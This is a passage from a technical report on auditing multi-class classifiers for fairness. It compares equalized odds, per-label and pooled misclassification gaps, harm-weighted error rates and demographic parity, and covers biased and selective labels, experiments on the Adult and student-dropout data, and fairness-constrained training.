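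Putzel and Lee acknowledge that this version lets a classifier offset a higher rate of one mistake with a lower rate of another. Suppose each of two groups has 300 people with each true label. In the first group, the lender gives 60 full-loan applicants a small loan, refuses 60 small-loan applicants, and gives a full loan to 60 people it should have refused. In the second, it refuses 60 full-loan applicants, gives 60 small-loan applicants a full loan, and gives a small loan to 60 people it should have refused. In both groups, every diagonal cell is 0.80 and every false detection rate is 0.10, so classwise odds holds. But the lender refuses 20% of small-loan applicants in the first group and none in the second.

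Putzel and Lee present classwise odds as less restrictive than the term-by-term version. But a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and fail classwise odds, because the false detection rate averages over several true labels and so depends on base rates. If the lender applied group a's pattern of mistakes to both groups of 900, their confusion matrices would be identical, but the false detection rate for refusals would be 0.08 in group a and 0.14 in group b, which has more small-loan applicants.

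Mean equalized odds combines the same two ingredients into one number. Alghamdi and colleagues define it as

max over k, a and b of (|TPRₖ(a) − TPRₖ(b)| + |FPRₖ(a) − FPRₖ(b)|) / 2.

TPRₖ(a) is the diagonal cell r(a,k,k), and FPRₖ(a) is Putzel and Lee's false detection rate for label k. The measure is zero exactly when classwise odds holds, so it misses the same differences between groups. For the two groups of 900 it is 1/9, because the diagonals match and averaging therefore halves the difference in false detection rates. Zhang and colleagues use the same average but compare each group with the whole population, which lowers the figure further.

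| Measure for the two groups of 900 | Value |
|---|---|
| Pooled misclassification gap | 0 |
| Per-label misclassification gap | 0 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 |
| Equalized odds, between groups | 0.22 |
| Equalized odds, against the population | 0.14 |
| Largest gap in false detection rates | 0.22 |
| Mean equalized odds, between groups | 0.11 |
| Mean equalized odds, against the population | 0.06 |

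With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender would fail both versions of equalized odds but pass mean equalized odds if the auditor compared groups with the population. An auditor who reports "equalized odds" should say which of these formulas they used.

### Weighting mistakes by harm

If some mistakes are worse than others, an auditor can specify by how much. Let c(k,j) be the cost of predicting j for someone whose true label is k, with a cost of zero for correct predictions. The harm-weighted error rate is

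h(a,k) = Σⱼ c(k,j) r(a,k,j).

When every mistake has a weight of 1, this is the per-label misclassification rate. Putzel and Lee allow such weights, as do Zhang and colleagues, but both put them in the loss that the classifier minimises, not in the fairness test. Putzel and Lee's weights can also depend on the group, so a designer can penalise the same mistake more heavily in one group than in another.

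Suppose the auditor of the 900-person groups chooses these costs:

| Mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Small loan instead of full loan | 1 |
| Refusal instead of small loan | 2 |
| Refusal instead of full loan | 3 |
| Full loan instead of small loan | 1 |
| Small loan instead of refusal | 1 |
| Full loan instead of refusal | 2 |

The average cost per applicant is 0.29 in group a and 0.40 in group b, so the lender treats group b worse. But if the auditor decides that an excessive loan does the borrower no harm and sets those costs to zero, the averages become 0.24 and 0.20, and group a is worse off. The auditor must therefore justify the costs it chooses, and borrowers, lenders and regulators may well disagree about them.

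Equalized odds avoids this choice. If two groups have identical confusion matrices, h(a,k) is the same in both for every label, whatever the costs. Conversely, if any error cell differs between the groups, an auditor can set its cost to 1 and all other costs to 0, and the weighted rates will differ. Equalized odds therefore holds exactly when people with the same true label face the same average harm in every group under every set of costs.

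This is a good reason to use equalized odds when people can't agree on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If they can agree, comparing K harm-weighted rates is enough, and equalized odds requires more than necessary. Both approaches assume that a given mistake is equally harmful in every group, which may be false, since a refusal, for example, may do more damage to someone with no savings.

### The share of people treated differently

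Sabato and colleagues measure how far a classifier is from equalized odds by the share of the population that it treats differently from a common baseline. This share, which they call "unfairness", is also known as disparate conditional prediction.

The baseline is a confusion matrix that describes how the classifier would treat everyone if it were fair. For each group a and true label k, the classifier's actual predictions are then a mixture. A share 1 − η(a,k) of these people receive predictions drawn from the baseline, and the rest receive predictions drawn from some other distribution. The measure is

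min over baselines of Σ P(A = a, Y = k) η(a,k),

where the sum runs over all groups and labels. Taking the minimum gives the classifier the benefit of the doubt, since nobody can observe the baseline. If the baseline's cells are b(k,j), the smallest possible share for each group and label is

η(a,k) = max over j of [1 − r(a,k,j) / b(k,j)],

leaving out any j for which b(k,j) is zero.

For the two groups of 900, the best baseline is a classifier that is always right. Suppose the baseline sometimes gave small loans to people who could repay full ones. The lender never does this in group b, so the baseline could not describe any of that group's 270 full-loan applicants, and all of them would count as treated differently. With the always-right baseline, only the 400 of 1,800 applicants whom the lender misclassifies count, so the measure is 2/9.

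An auditor can also treat some mistakes as equivalent. Sabato and colleagues give the example of predicting votes, where confusing a voter's party with either of two similar parties might count as the same mistake. Merging mistakes never raises the measure. If all the lender's mistakes count as equivalent, the measure falls to zero. If only the direction matters, it is 160/1,800, or 0.09, and comes entirely from small-loan applicants, because they are the only ones the lender can misclassify in both directions.

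With two labels, trying a short list of baselines gives the exact value of the measure. Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient exact method for more labels, so they calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they consider one prediction at a time against all the others, which gives only 0.13 for this lender. They get the upper bound by searching for a good baseline.

Because the measure is a share of the whole population, rare labels have little effect on it. Suppose 1% of each of two equally large groups has a disease, and a classifier misses 20% of the cases in one group and 40% in the other. The equalized odds gap is at least 0.20, but the disease adds only 0.00125 to the measure. Sabato and colleagues write that a rare disease misdiagnosed twice as often in one group would produce a high value, but the weights in their formula keep the value low. An auditor can correct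 for this by dividing the amount a label adds by the label's share of the population, which in this example gives 12.5% of the people with the disease.

Their approach can also show that a lender fails equalized odds when nobody outside the company can see the confusion matrices. Suppose the lender publishes only its overall error rate, the base rates, and the number of people in each group who get each answer. If equalized odds held, both groups would share one confusion matrix, and their different base rates would have to produce the same 350 full loans, 350 small loans and 200 refusals. The groups differ only in how many people could repay a full loan and how many only a small one, so those two kinds of applicant would need the same chance of each answer. The lender would then misclassify at least 41% of all applicants. It misclassifies 22%, so it can't satisfy equalized odds.

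### When the misclassification rate is enough

The main practical objection to equalized odds is that it requires much more data. A confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free cells for each group, compared with K misclassification rates. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and 100 people in a group have the same true label. If it misclassifies 10% of them and spreads the mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels, each wrong cell contains about one person. By a common rule of thumb, the chi-square test needs an expected count of at least five per cell, so the auditor couldn't rely on it. The ten mistakes would still give a rough estimate of the misclassification rate.

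Sparse cells also make equalized odds harder to enforce. When Putzel and Lee adjusted classifiers to satisfy it, the disparity on new data increased for three of their four datasets.

Equalized odds can also reduce accuracy more than the per-label condition does. Every classifier that meets equalized odds within a tolerance ε also meets the per-label condition within ε, so the best classifier under equalized odds can't be more accurate than the best one under the per-label condition. Infra-marginality also becomes a bigger problem, because the error rates of groups with different probability distributions would have to match by coincidence in each of K(K − 1) cells.

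For some tasks, counting each kind of mistake separately is unnecessary. Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to send patients' messages to one of ten departments, and any wrong department returns the message, which delays the reply by a day. Every mistake then does the same harm, so the per-label misclassification rate is the harm-weighted rate. The classifier would still violate equalized odds if older patients' misrouted messages went to cardiology and younger patients' went to dermatology, even though the delay is the same.

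Putzel and Lee suggest that equal diagonals may also be enough when every outcome is favourable, as it is for the college's accepted applicants. This is less convincing, because the kind of mistake still matters. A student who deserved a place in the honours programme is probably better off with a scholarship than with neither.

When labels have a natural order, an auditor can compromise by recording only whether each mistake was too high or too low. This leaves 2K − 2 free rates per group, because people with the highest or lowest label can be misclassified in only one direction. With ten labels there are 18 rates, compared with 90 for equalized odds and 10 for the per-label rates. In the 900-person example, this test detects the gap of 2/9 among small-loan applicants. It still misses the difference among misclassified full-loan applicants, who get small loans in group a and refusals in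 group b.

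## The case for demographic parity where true labels cannot be trusted

Equalized odds and both misclassification rates compare a classifier's predictions with recorded labels. If those labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, these measures can be misleading. Demographic parity uses only the group and the prediction, so wrong labels can't distort it.

Some labels are more trustworthy than others. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) contrasts loan repayment, which a bank can observe, with past hiring decisions, which may contain discrimination. Often the label is only a proxy for what matters. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of arrest data, which depend partly on which neighbourhoods the police target, and medical records,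 which lack diagnoses for people with poor access to care. Zafar and colleagues, whose case for equal error rates relies on verifiable labels, accept that parity is appealing when the only labels are unreliable past decisions, as in some recruitment and lending.

### A classifier that copies biased records

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a lender. In each group, 400 could repay a full loan, 300 only a small one and 300 neither. Loan officers recorded these labels, but they put down a fifth of the women who could repay a full loan, 80 people, as able to repay only a small one. A classifier then learns to reproduce the records exactly:

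| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, by recorded label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misclassified, by actual label | 80/1,000 = 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Misclassified among those who could actually repay a full loan | 80/400 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Given a full loan | 320/1,000 = 0.32 | 400/1,000 = 0.40 | 0.08 |

An auditor who relies on the records would find no misclassification gap and no violation of equalized odds. The same auditor would fail a classifier that was right about everyone, because it would give a full loan to 80 of the 380 women listed in the records under "small loan". Its apparent error rate would be 0.21 for those 380 women and zero for men.

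If an auditor knows that at most a share δ of a group's labels is wrong, the group's pooled misclassification rate is off by at most δ, because each wrong label affects only whether that person's prediction counts as correct. With at most 2% of labels wrong in each group, the pooled gap is off by at most four percentage points. Per-label rates can be off by more than the share of wrong labels. In the example, 8% of the women's labels are wrong, which moves one of the correct classifier's per-label rates by 21 percentage points.

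Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of biased labels on real data with two outcomes. They changed a fifth of the positive training labels in a disadvantaged group to negative, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them on labels they had not altered. They measured the gap in true positive rates, which equals the gap in per-label misclassification rates for the positive label:

| Data and prediction | Disadvantaged group | Gap with original labels | Gap with a fifth changed |
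|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Women | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| NIH: disease in chest images | Women | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin conditions | People with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| COMPAS: no reoffending | African Americans | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Folktables: employment | People of non-white ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The effect was largest where a person's group could be predicted almost perfectly from the other features, which let the classifier learn a harsher standard for that group alone. In COMPAS and Folktables, group was much harder to predict, and the gap did not grow significantly even when Ceccon and colleagues changed every positive label in the group. The unaltered test labels may themselves be biased, so these figures show only the effect of the added bias.

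### What parity assumes instead

In the lender's case, an auditor who has never seen a true label can detect the problem from the demographic parity gap of 0.08, but only because women and men have the same true base rates. Suppose instead that 500 of the women could repay a full loan, 200 a small one and 300 neither. If the loan officers again downgrade a fifth of the women in the top category, the women's records show 400, 300 and 300, the same as the men's. The classifier then satisfies parity while denying a full loan to 100 women who could repay one.

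Anyone who uses parity to detect biased records therefore has to assume something about actual base rates instead of trusting the labels. Some people defend parity without that assumption. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), they argue that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance, so resources should go to them in proportion to their size. This argument is about what groups deserve, so evidence about repayment could not refute it.

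The two kinds of measure come apart completely in extreme cases. Denis and colleagues define the demographic parity gap for two groups as the largest difference in prediction rates over all labels. A perfect classifier, which has no misclassification gap, gives each label to exactly the people who have it, so its parity gap is the largest difference in base rates:

max over j, a and b of |π(a,j) − π(b,j)|.

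Suppose three labels are equally common among men and among women. If a lender classifies every man correctly but assigns each woman a label at random, with equal probability, the demographic parity gap is zero, even though the lender misclassifies two-thirds of the women.

| Classifier | Base rates | Misclassification gap, pooled and per-label | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for both groups | 20%, 30%, 50% and 50%, 30%, 20% | 0 | 0.30 |
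| Perfect for men, lottery for women | A third each in both groups | 2/3 | 0 |

Both gaps can also be zero when the lender makes different kinds of mistakes about each group, as with the two groups of 900 applicants.

Grazioso and colleagues call demographic parity "non-conservative" because enforcing it usually changes the existing distribution of outcomes. By contrast, a classifier that perfectly reproduces that distribution passes any test based on error rates. If past injustice produced the distribution, this difference is a reason to prefer parity.

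Dutch institutions already use parity where true labels are missing. Bargh and colleagues describe two examples. One is an investigation of whether students who received a government grant were eligible for it. The other is an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for profiling systems that select people for closer inspection. Both rely on "representativity", which requires a group's share of the people selected to equal its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to demographic parity. They warn that such studies cannot reveal unequal error rates, and they advise investigators to look for differences in base rates before interpreting the result.

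### Relevant differences and careless selection

Critics object that parity disregards differences that ought to affect the decision. When base rates differ, parity forces a classifier to make mistakes, and one can calculate how many at least. The distribution of predictions in a group can differ from its distribution of true labels only if the classifier misclassifies some members. If two groups get the same distribution of predictions, their pooled misclassification rates must therefore satisfy

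P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) + P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = b) ≥ d,

where d, as before, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their base rates. For the lender at the start of the report, d is 0.30, so under parity it would have to misclassify at least 15% of one group.

The pooled misclassification gap can still be zero if the lender misclassifies exactly 15% of each group. To do so, it would have to give full loans to women who could repay nothing (15% of all the women) and refuse men who could repay in full (15% of all the men). Zafar and colleagues call this reverse discrimination and cite Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern.

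When the records are biased, some of these apparent mistakes are corrections, but only if the lender picks the right people. The 80 women whom loan officers wrongly downgraded are among the 380 listed under "small loan", and the lender can reach parity by giving full loans to 80 of those 380. If it picks the 80 downgraded women, every decision is correct. If it picks at random, it will find about 17 of them on average and give the other 63 loans to women who can't repay that much, while 63 downgraded women still get too little. The lender then misclassifies about 126 women, compared with 80 before it enforced parity.

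Careless selection can also give a group a bad record. The firm in Dwork and colleagues' example selected carelessly on purpose, but Barocas and colleagues point out that a company may also do so unintentionally because it has less experience with one group, or less training data on it. In the lottery example, two-thirds of the women who get a full loan can't repay it. If the lender trains its next classifier on those defaults without allowing for how it chose the borrowers, the classifier may learn to treat women as poor risks.

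A further objection is that labels too biased for an audit are also too biased for training. Barocas and colleagues suggest that if people can't agree on an adequate label, the right response may be to suspend the use of machine learning for that decision. Parity doesn't remove this problem. The method of Denis and colleagues, for example, enforces parity using unlabelled data, but it first needs labelled data to estimate each person's class probabilities. *Fairness guarantees in multi-class classification with demographic parity* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to more than two groups. In both versions, parity fixes the share of each group that gets each answer, but the possibly biased labels still influence which people get it.

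### Conditional demographic parity

One response to the objection about relevant differences is to compare only people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Let R be a characteristic such as income band. Conditional demographic parity requires, for every label j, every value r and every pair of groups,

P(Ŷ = j | A = a, R = r) = P(Ŷ = j | A = b, R = r).

Grazioso and colleagues extended this condition from two labels to any number. In the following example, a lender treats women and men in the same income band alike:

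| Income band | Women | Men | Full loan | Small loan | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 600 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Low | 800 | 400 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The conditional gap is zero, but the lender gives full loans to 20% of all women and 40% of all men, so ordinary parity fails by 20 percentage points.

The choice of R can decide whether a classifier passes. Without R, the condition is ordinary demographic parity, and if R is the true label, the condition is equalized odds. If R includes every feature the classifier uses, any rule that gives people with the same features the same answer will pass, even one that judges applicants by neighbourhood alone.

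Barocas and colleagues warn against conditioning on the means of discrimination. An employer might demand more education than the job needs because fewer members of one group have it, and comparing only people with equal education would then hide the discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues compare the choice of R to the test of objective justification in EU law, because in both cases someone must argue that the difference is a legitimate reason for unequal outcomes. For the lender, income affects the ability to repay, but women's lower incomes may themselves result from unfair pay.

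Conditional parity is most useful when the conditioning variable R is easier to verify than the true label. A bank can check an applicant's income today, but it may not know for years whether the applicant will repay. The drawback is that each rate is estimated from a smaller sample, since dividing applicants into five income bands creates five times as many rates to estimate.

### Labels that only acceptance reveals

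Even when labels are accurate, they may be missing for people whom the decision-maker turned away. For example, a lender learns whether someone repays only after granting a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study the problem for decisions to accept or refuse. They prove that a fairness gap of zero among accepted people doesn't imply a gap of zero overall. For binary equal opportunity, the gap among accepted people is uninformative because it is always zero. In lending, for example, equal opportunity takes the applicants in each group who would repay and compares what share of them got a loan. Among people who got loans, that share is always 100%.

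With three outcomes, a lender can observe some mistakes but not others. A default shows that a loan was too large, but nothing shows that a borrower with a small loan could have repaid a full one, or that a refused applicant could have repaid anything. For the lender at the start of the report, this reverses the comparison between women and men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 520 | 1,570 |
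| Loans that were too large | 130 (25%) | 200 (13%) |
| Applicants who got less than they could repay | 120 | 360 |
| All misclassified applicants | 250/1,000 = 25% | 560/2,000 = 28% |

The lender would conclude from its loan records that it makes far more mistakes about women, although its overall misclassification rate is higher for men.

One remedy is to predict the missing labels, but this adds its own bias. Suppose a lender refuses a share r(a) of group a, and a model fills in whether those people would have repaid. Let b(a) be the predicted minus the actual share of repayers among them. Valdrighi and colleagues show that

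measured accuracy gap = true accuracy gap − [r(a) b(a) − r(b) b(b)].

Suppose the lender is right about 80% of women and 83% of men, and refuses half of the women and a fifth of the men. If the model underestimates the share of would-be repayers by ten points among refused applicants of each sex, measured accuracy rises by five points for women and two for men, so both figures become 85%. Valdrighi and colleagues guarantee a true gap of at most ε by requiring the measured gap and the bias term each to be at most ε/2.

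The lender can't calculate the bias term directly, since it depends on labels nobody has seen. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people the lender accepted in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. Their method encourages the lender to accept some people it would otherwise refuse. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system with access to every label.

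The analysis leaves out demographic parity because an auditor can measure it directly from the predictions on file for every applicant. This is a practical advantage, but parity can't substitute for the missing error rates, because a lender can satisfy it and still refuse many more creditworthy women than creditworthy men.

### When parity and equalized odds can hold together

With two outcomes and unequal base rates, a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if its predictions are independent of the true labels. Let p(a) be the share of group a that would repay. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), so the share accepted is

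P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = p(a) × TPR + (1 − p(a)) × FPR.

Subtracting the same expression for group b gives a parity gap of

|p(a) − p(b)| × |TPR − FPR|.

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier accepts people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate, so it is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. Of its experienced workers, 33% repay on time, compared with 10% of its young workers:

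| Classifier | TPR, experienced and young | FPR, experienced and young | Share selected, experienced and young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies both criteria | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Satisfies equalized odds | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.43 and 0.34 |
| Satisfies parity | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.10 and 0.26 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

With three or more outcomes, an informative classifier can satisfy both. Let M be the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is P(Ŷ = j | Y = k), which is the same for every group under equalized odds. Write π(a) for the list of group a's base rates. The prediction shares in group a are then M π(a), and parity holds when

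M [π(a) − π(b)] = 0

for every pair of groups. In the language of linear algebra, the differences in base rates must lie in the null space of M, the set of vectors that M turns into zero.

Grazioso and colleagues prove that this can happen with unequal base rates and informative predictions only if the rank of M, its number of linearly independent columns, is from 2 to K − 1. If the rank is K, M maps only the zero vector to zero, so the base rates must be equal. If the rank is 1, all the columns are identical, so the predictions are independent of the true labels. With two labels, the rank can only be 1 or 2, so one of these two cases always applies.

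Suppose a hospital's classifier can recognise routine cases but can't tell urgent cases from emergencies:

| True label | Predicted routine | Predicted urgent | Predicted emergency | Share of younger patients | Share of older patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40% | 20% |
| Emergency | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20% | 40% |
| Routine | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 40% | 40% |

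Each row here is a column of M. The urgent and emergency rows are identical, so M has rank 2, and how a group divides between those two labels does not affect the predictions. The classifier labels 38% of each age group routine, 34% urgent and 28% emergency, so parity and equalized odds both hold. The pooled misclassification rates still differ slightly, 0.40 for younger patients and 0.42 for older ones, because the classifier is wrong about emergencies more often than about urgent cases.

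The two criteria are compatible here only because the classifier lacks information. Twice as many older patients have emergencies, but the hospital labels the same share of both groups as emergencies. If the hospital added a test that distinguished emergencies from urgent cases, it would make fewer mistakes, and at least one of the criteria would fail.

This can happen even when two labels don't look identical. Suppose a lender never offers small loans. It gives a full loan to everyone who could repay one, refuses everyone who could repay nothing, and tosses a coin for everyone who could repay only a small loan. If the base rates for full, small and no repayment were 30%, 40% and 30% in one group and 40%, 20% and 40% in the other, the lender would give full loans to half of each group.

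Grazioso and colleagues expect such matches to be very rare in practice. The differences in base rates come from the population, while M depends on the model and even on random choices during training, so such a match would occur only by chance unless a designer intervened.

These results concern exact equality, so an auditor who allows a tolerance may find that both criteria hold. In the mortgage example, the classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a parity gap of 0.09, within a tolerance of 0.10. With more labels, the parity gap under equalized odds is at most d times the largest difference between two entries in the same row of M, so it is small whenever the groups' base rates are similar. But an auditor needs trustworthy base rates to calculate this limit, and biased labels do not provide them.

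## What experiments show when the measures are computed and enforced

Grazioso and colleagues computed several fairness measures for the same classifiers. In one case, the equalized odds gap was nine times the pooled misclassification gap, although measures with different definitions can still give similar results for most real classifiers.

Grazioso and colleagues used two datasets. Adult contains 48,842 records from the US census, and researchers normally use it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To get a third label, they split the lower earners by education, at roughly the level of a high-school diploma. After they dropped incomplete records, 39% of people had a low income and less education, 36% had a low income and more education, and 25% had a high income. The other dataset covers 4,424 undergraduates, of whom 32% had dropped out, 18% were still enrolled and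 50% had graduated.

The classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They were evaluated with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each dataset is split into ten parts, each part is used to test a forest trained on the other nine, and the ten results are averaged. The forests correctly labeled 66% of people in Adult and 77% of students.

### Four measures on the same classifiers

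| Data and groups | Pooled misclassification gap | Per-label misclassification gap, any one label | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: sex | 0.037 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.323 |
| Adult: white or not | 0.031 | at most 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.146 |
| Adult: sex and race combined | 0.064 | at most 0.358 | 0.361 | 0.346 |
| Students: gender | 0.054 | at most 0.117 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
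| Students: international or not | 0.116 | at most 0.263 | 0.416 | 0.172 |
| Students: gender and international status combined | 0.243 | at most 0.446 | 0.614 | 0.484 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, four of these six audits pass on the pooled rate, and none passes on equalized odds or demographic parity.

Grazioso and colleagues report the accuracy gap, which equals the pooled misclassification gap, but no per-label gaps. The per-label column is derived from their one-versus-rest tests. If an auditor merges every label except k after the classifier is trained, the true positive rate is still the share of people with true label k who are classified correctly. The equalized odds gap in that test is the larger of the gaps in the true and false positive rates, so the per-label misclassification gap for k can't exceed it.

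For sex in Adult, the test that compares "low income, more education" with the other labels has an equalized odds gap of 0.3342, the same as the full three-label audit. Barring a coincidence in all ten folds, the largest difference between the two confusion matrices must therefore be in the share of this label's members whom the classifier classifies correctly.

Among lower earners with more education, the misclassification rates of women and men differ by 33 percentage points, although their pooled rates differ by less than four. A per-label audit detects all of this gap, and equalized odds adds nothing further, so the important choice in this case is between the pooled rate and the per-label rate. Equalized odds does seem to add something for gender among the students, where no single label has an average misclassification gap above 0.117 but the equalized odds gap is 0.149. The largest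 difference there is probably in one particular kind of mistake.

The pooled accuracy gap between the sexes in Adult is only 0.037 because two larger differences nearly cancel. In the test of high income against the rest, confusing the two lower-income labels no longer counts as a mistake, and the gap rises to 0.125. Together, the three one-versus-rest results show that, for the sex with more mistakes overall, the classifier makes mistakes involving the high-income label about 12 percentage points more often and confuses the two lower-income labels about 9 points less often. That sex is almost certainly men, since most of the high earners in Adult are men.

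Country of birth explains little of the parity gap between women and men. When Grazioso and colleagues compared the sexes separately among people born in the United States and people born elsewhere, the largest gap was 0.333, compared with 0.323 without this condition. This is a weak test of conditional parity, because country of birth was unlikely to explain a difference between the sexes.

### A constructed target and very small groups

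The large gaps in Adult depend on an unusual prediction task. Because education defines two of the three labels, Grazioso and colleagues removed it from the features, so the forests had to predict a person's schooling from their occupation, age and other details. Anyone using such a classifier in practice could ask people about their education instead. The experiment is good evidence that the measures can disagree widely on real people's records, but it doesn't show how often they do.

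The student data has natural labels but very few international students. International men make up 0.68% of it, or about 30 people, an average of three per test fold. International women number about 80, or eight per fold. With folds of this size, even if the forests were right about 77.5% of every group, chance alone would produce an average accuracy gap of nearly 0.3 between the four combined groups. The reported gap is 0.243, so it is no evidence that the classifier treats these groups differently.

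The same calculation for international students as a single group gives an expected gap of about 0.10 from chance, and the reported gap is 0.116. Only the gender comparison uses large groups. Chance would produce a gap of about 0.03 in that comparison, and the reported gap is 0.054.

The small sample affects equalized odds more, because this measure divides the three international men in a fold by true label. Most cells then contain one man or none, and a rate based on one person can only be 0 or 1. The gap of 0.614 for the combined groups is therefore almost no evidence about the classifier.

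Grazioso and colleagues also tried adding synthetic students to the training data until every combination of group and label was equally common, while leaving the test data alone. For gender, where the groups are large enough to compare, the effect was small and mixed:

| Students, by gender | Original training data | With synthetic students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| Pooled misclassification gap | 0.054 | 0.061 |
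| Equalized odds gap | 0.149 | 0.165 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.235 | 0.215 |

Balancing the data lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and slightly widened two of the three gaps. For the combined groups, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.614 to 0.900, while the pooled gap fell from 0.243 to 0.226. With three men in a fold, a few changed predictions can produce this result.

### How much one-versus-rest testing distorts

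A designer can merge three labels into two before training a new binary classifier. Alternatively, an auditor can keep the three-label classifier and merge the labels only when measuring fairness.

When Grazioso and colleagues merge the other two labels before training, to classify students as "enrolled" or not, the accuracy gap across groups defined by gender and international status is 0.404, compared with 0.243 in the three-label audit. They explain that only 18% of students are still enrolled, so the binary forest tends to predict the merged majority class. It correctly classifies 92% of the students who are not enrolled but only 42% of those who are.

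However, this comparison changes the classifier as well as the measure. Merging the labels only after training gave a gap of 0.281. About 0.12 of the 0.161 difference therefore comes from training a different classifier, and only about 0.04 from changing the measure. The figures also come from the same tiny groups as before.

The results for sex in Adult are better evidence. They all describe the same three-label classifier:

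| Gap between women and men | All three labels | Low income, less education vs rest | Low income, more education vs rest | High income vs rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.125 |
| Equalized odds | 0.334 | 0.091 | 0.334 | 0.178 |
| Demographic parity | 0.323 | 0.049 | 0.323 | 0.274 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, this classifier would pass on all three measures if an auditor ran only the test on low income and less education, but fail on all three if the auditor ran only the test on high income. It would fail the high-income test on accuracy even though the three-label accuracy gap is well within the tolerance.

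Running the test on every label removes some of the distortion. Demographic parity is computed for one predicted label at a time, so the largest one-versus-rest gap equals the three-label gap. Per-label misclassification rates also stay the same, because merging the other labels doesn't change which people with true label k are classified correctly.

Every mistake involves two labels, the true one and the predicted one, so it counts as a mistake in exactly two of the one-versus-rest tests. A group's pooled misclassification rate is therefore half the sum of its error rates on those tests. For the 1,000 women in the lender's example, the three tests have 115, 205 and 180 mistakes, for a total of 500, which is twice the lender's 250 mistakes. The auditor has to add up the rates for each group before comparing groups, because the gaps between groups on individual tests can have opposite signs.

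Equalized odds is the only one of these measures that an auditor can't recover from separate tests of each label. For gender among the students, the three tests give gaps of 0.090, 0.090 and 0.117, all below the three-label gap of 0.149. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that auditors should measure multi-class decisions with multi-class metrics. This is sound advice, and computing the full confusion matrices is no harder than running K separate tests. But if the auditor tests every label, their objection to separate tests is much weaker for misclassification rates and parity than for equalized odds.

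### Writing a limit on misclassification into training

Once an audit finds a gap, a designer may want to retrain the classifier with a limit on it. The obvious method is to minimise the classifier's training loss subject to

|P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) − P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = b)| ≤ ε.

Constraining error rates during training is hard because an error rate changes in jumps. A small shift in the decision boundary has no effect on the rate unless it changes someone's predicted class, so gradient-based training methods have no slope to follow.

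Zafar and colleagues replace the error rate with something smoother. Let d(x) be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the side where the classifier predicts 1, and code the true label y as 1 or −1. They define

g = min(0, y × d(x)).

This is zero for people whom the classifier gets right. For the others it is minus their distance from the boundary, so it measures how badly wrong the prediction is. With group membership coded as 0 or 1, they require the covariance between group and g to lie between −c and c. With N₀ and N₁ people in the two groups and N in total, this covariance equals

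(N₀N₁ / N²) × (average g in group 1 − average g in group 0).

The method therefore limits the gap in the average depth of mistakes, which is only a proxy for the gap in error rates. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of one group at a distance of 2 and 20% of the other at a distance of 1, the average is −0.2 in both groups, so the covariance is zero even though the error rates differ by ten percentage points.

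Zafar and colleagues limit the false positive or false negative rate instead by setting g to zero for everyone with the other true label. This version has a further weakness when base rates differ, because the averages are still taken over the whole group, not just people with the relevant label. A group with a larger share of people with that label then needs a lower error rate among them to reach the same average. Training is also not guaranteed to find the best solution, although they report that standard heuristics work well in practice.

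Ye and Xie avoid the stand-in by including variables zᵢ (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one) in the training problem. Limiting the accuracy gap to at most ε then takes two linear inequalities in these variables, one for each sign of the gap. Counting only people with a given true label would give the per-label version.

Their starting point is the support vector machine, a classifier that tries to place every person on the correct side of a boundary with a margin of at least 1. Let uᵢ be the amount by which person i falls short of that margin. They minimise

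(1/N) Σ zᵢ(uᵢ − t) + λ‖w‖² + ρ × (accuracy gap).

Here t is the shortfall above which a prediction counts as wrong, w holds the classifier's coefficients, and λ and ρ set the importance of simplicity and fairness. Without the fairness term, the best choice is zᵢ = 1 exactly when uᵢ is at most t. Adding the fairness term makes the choice of z a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and Ye and Xie interpret the people with zᵢ = 1 as a fairer selection of training data.

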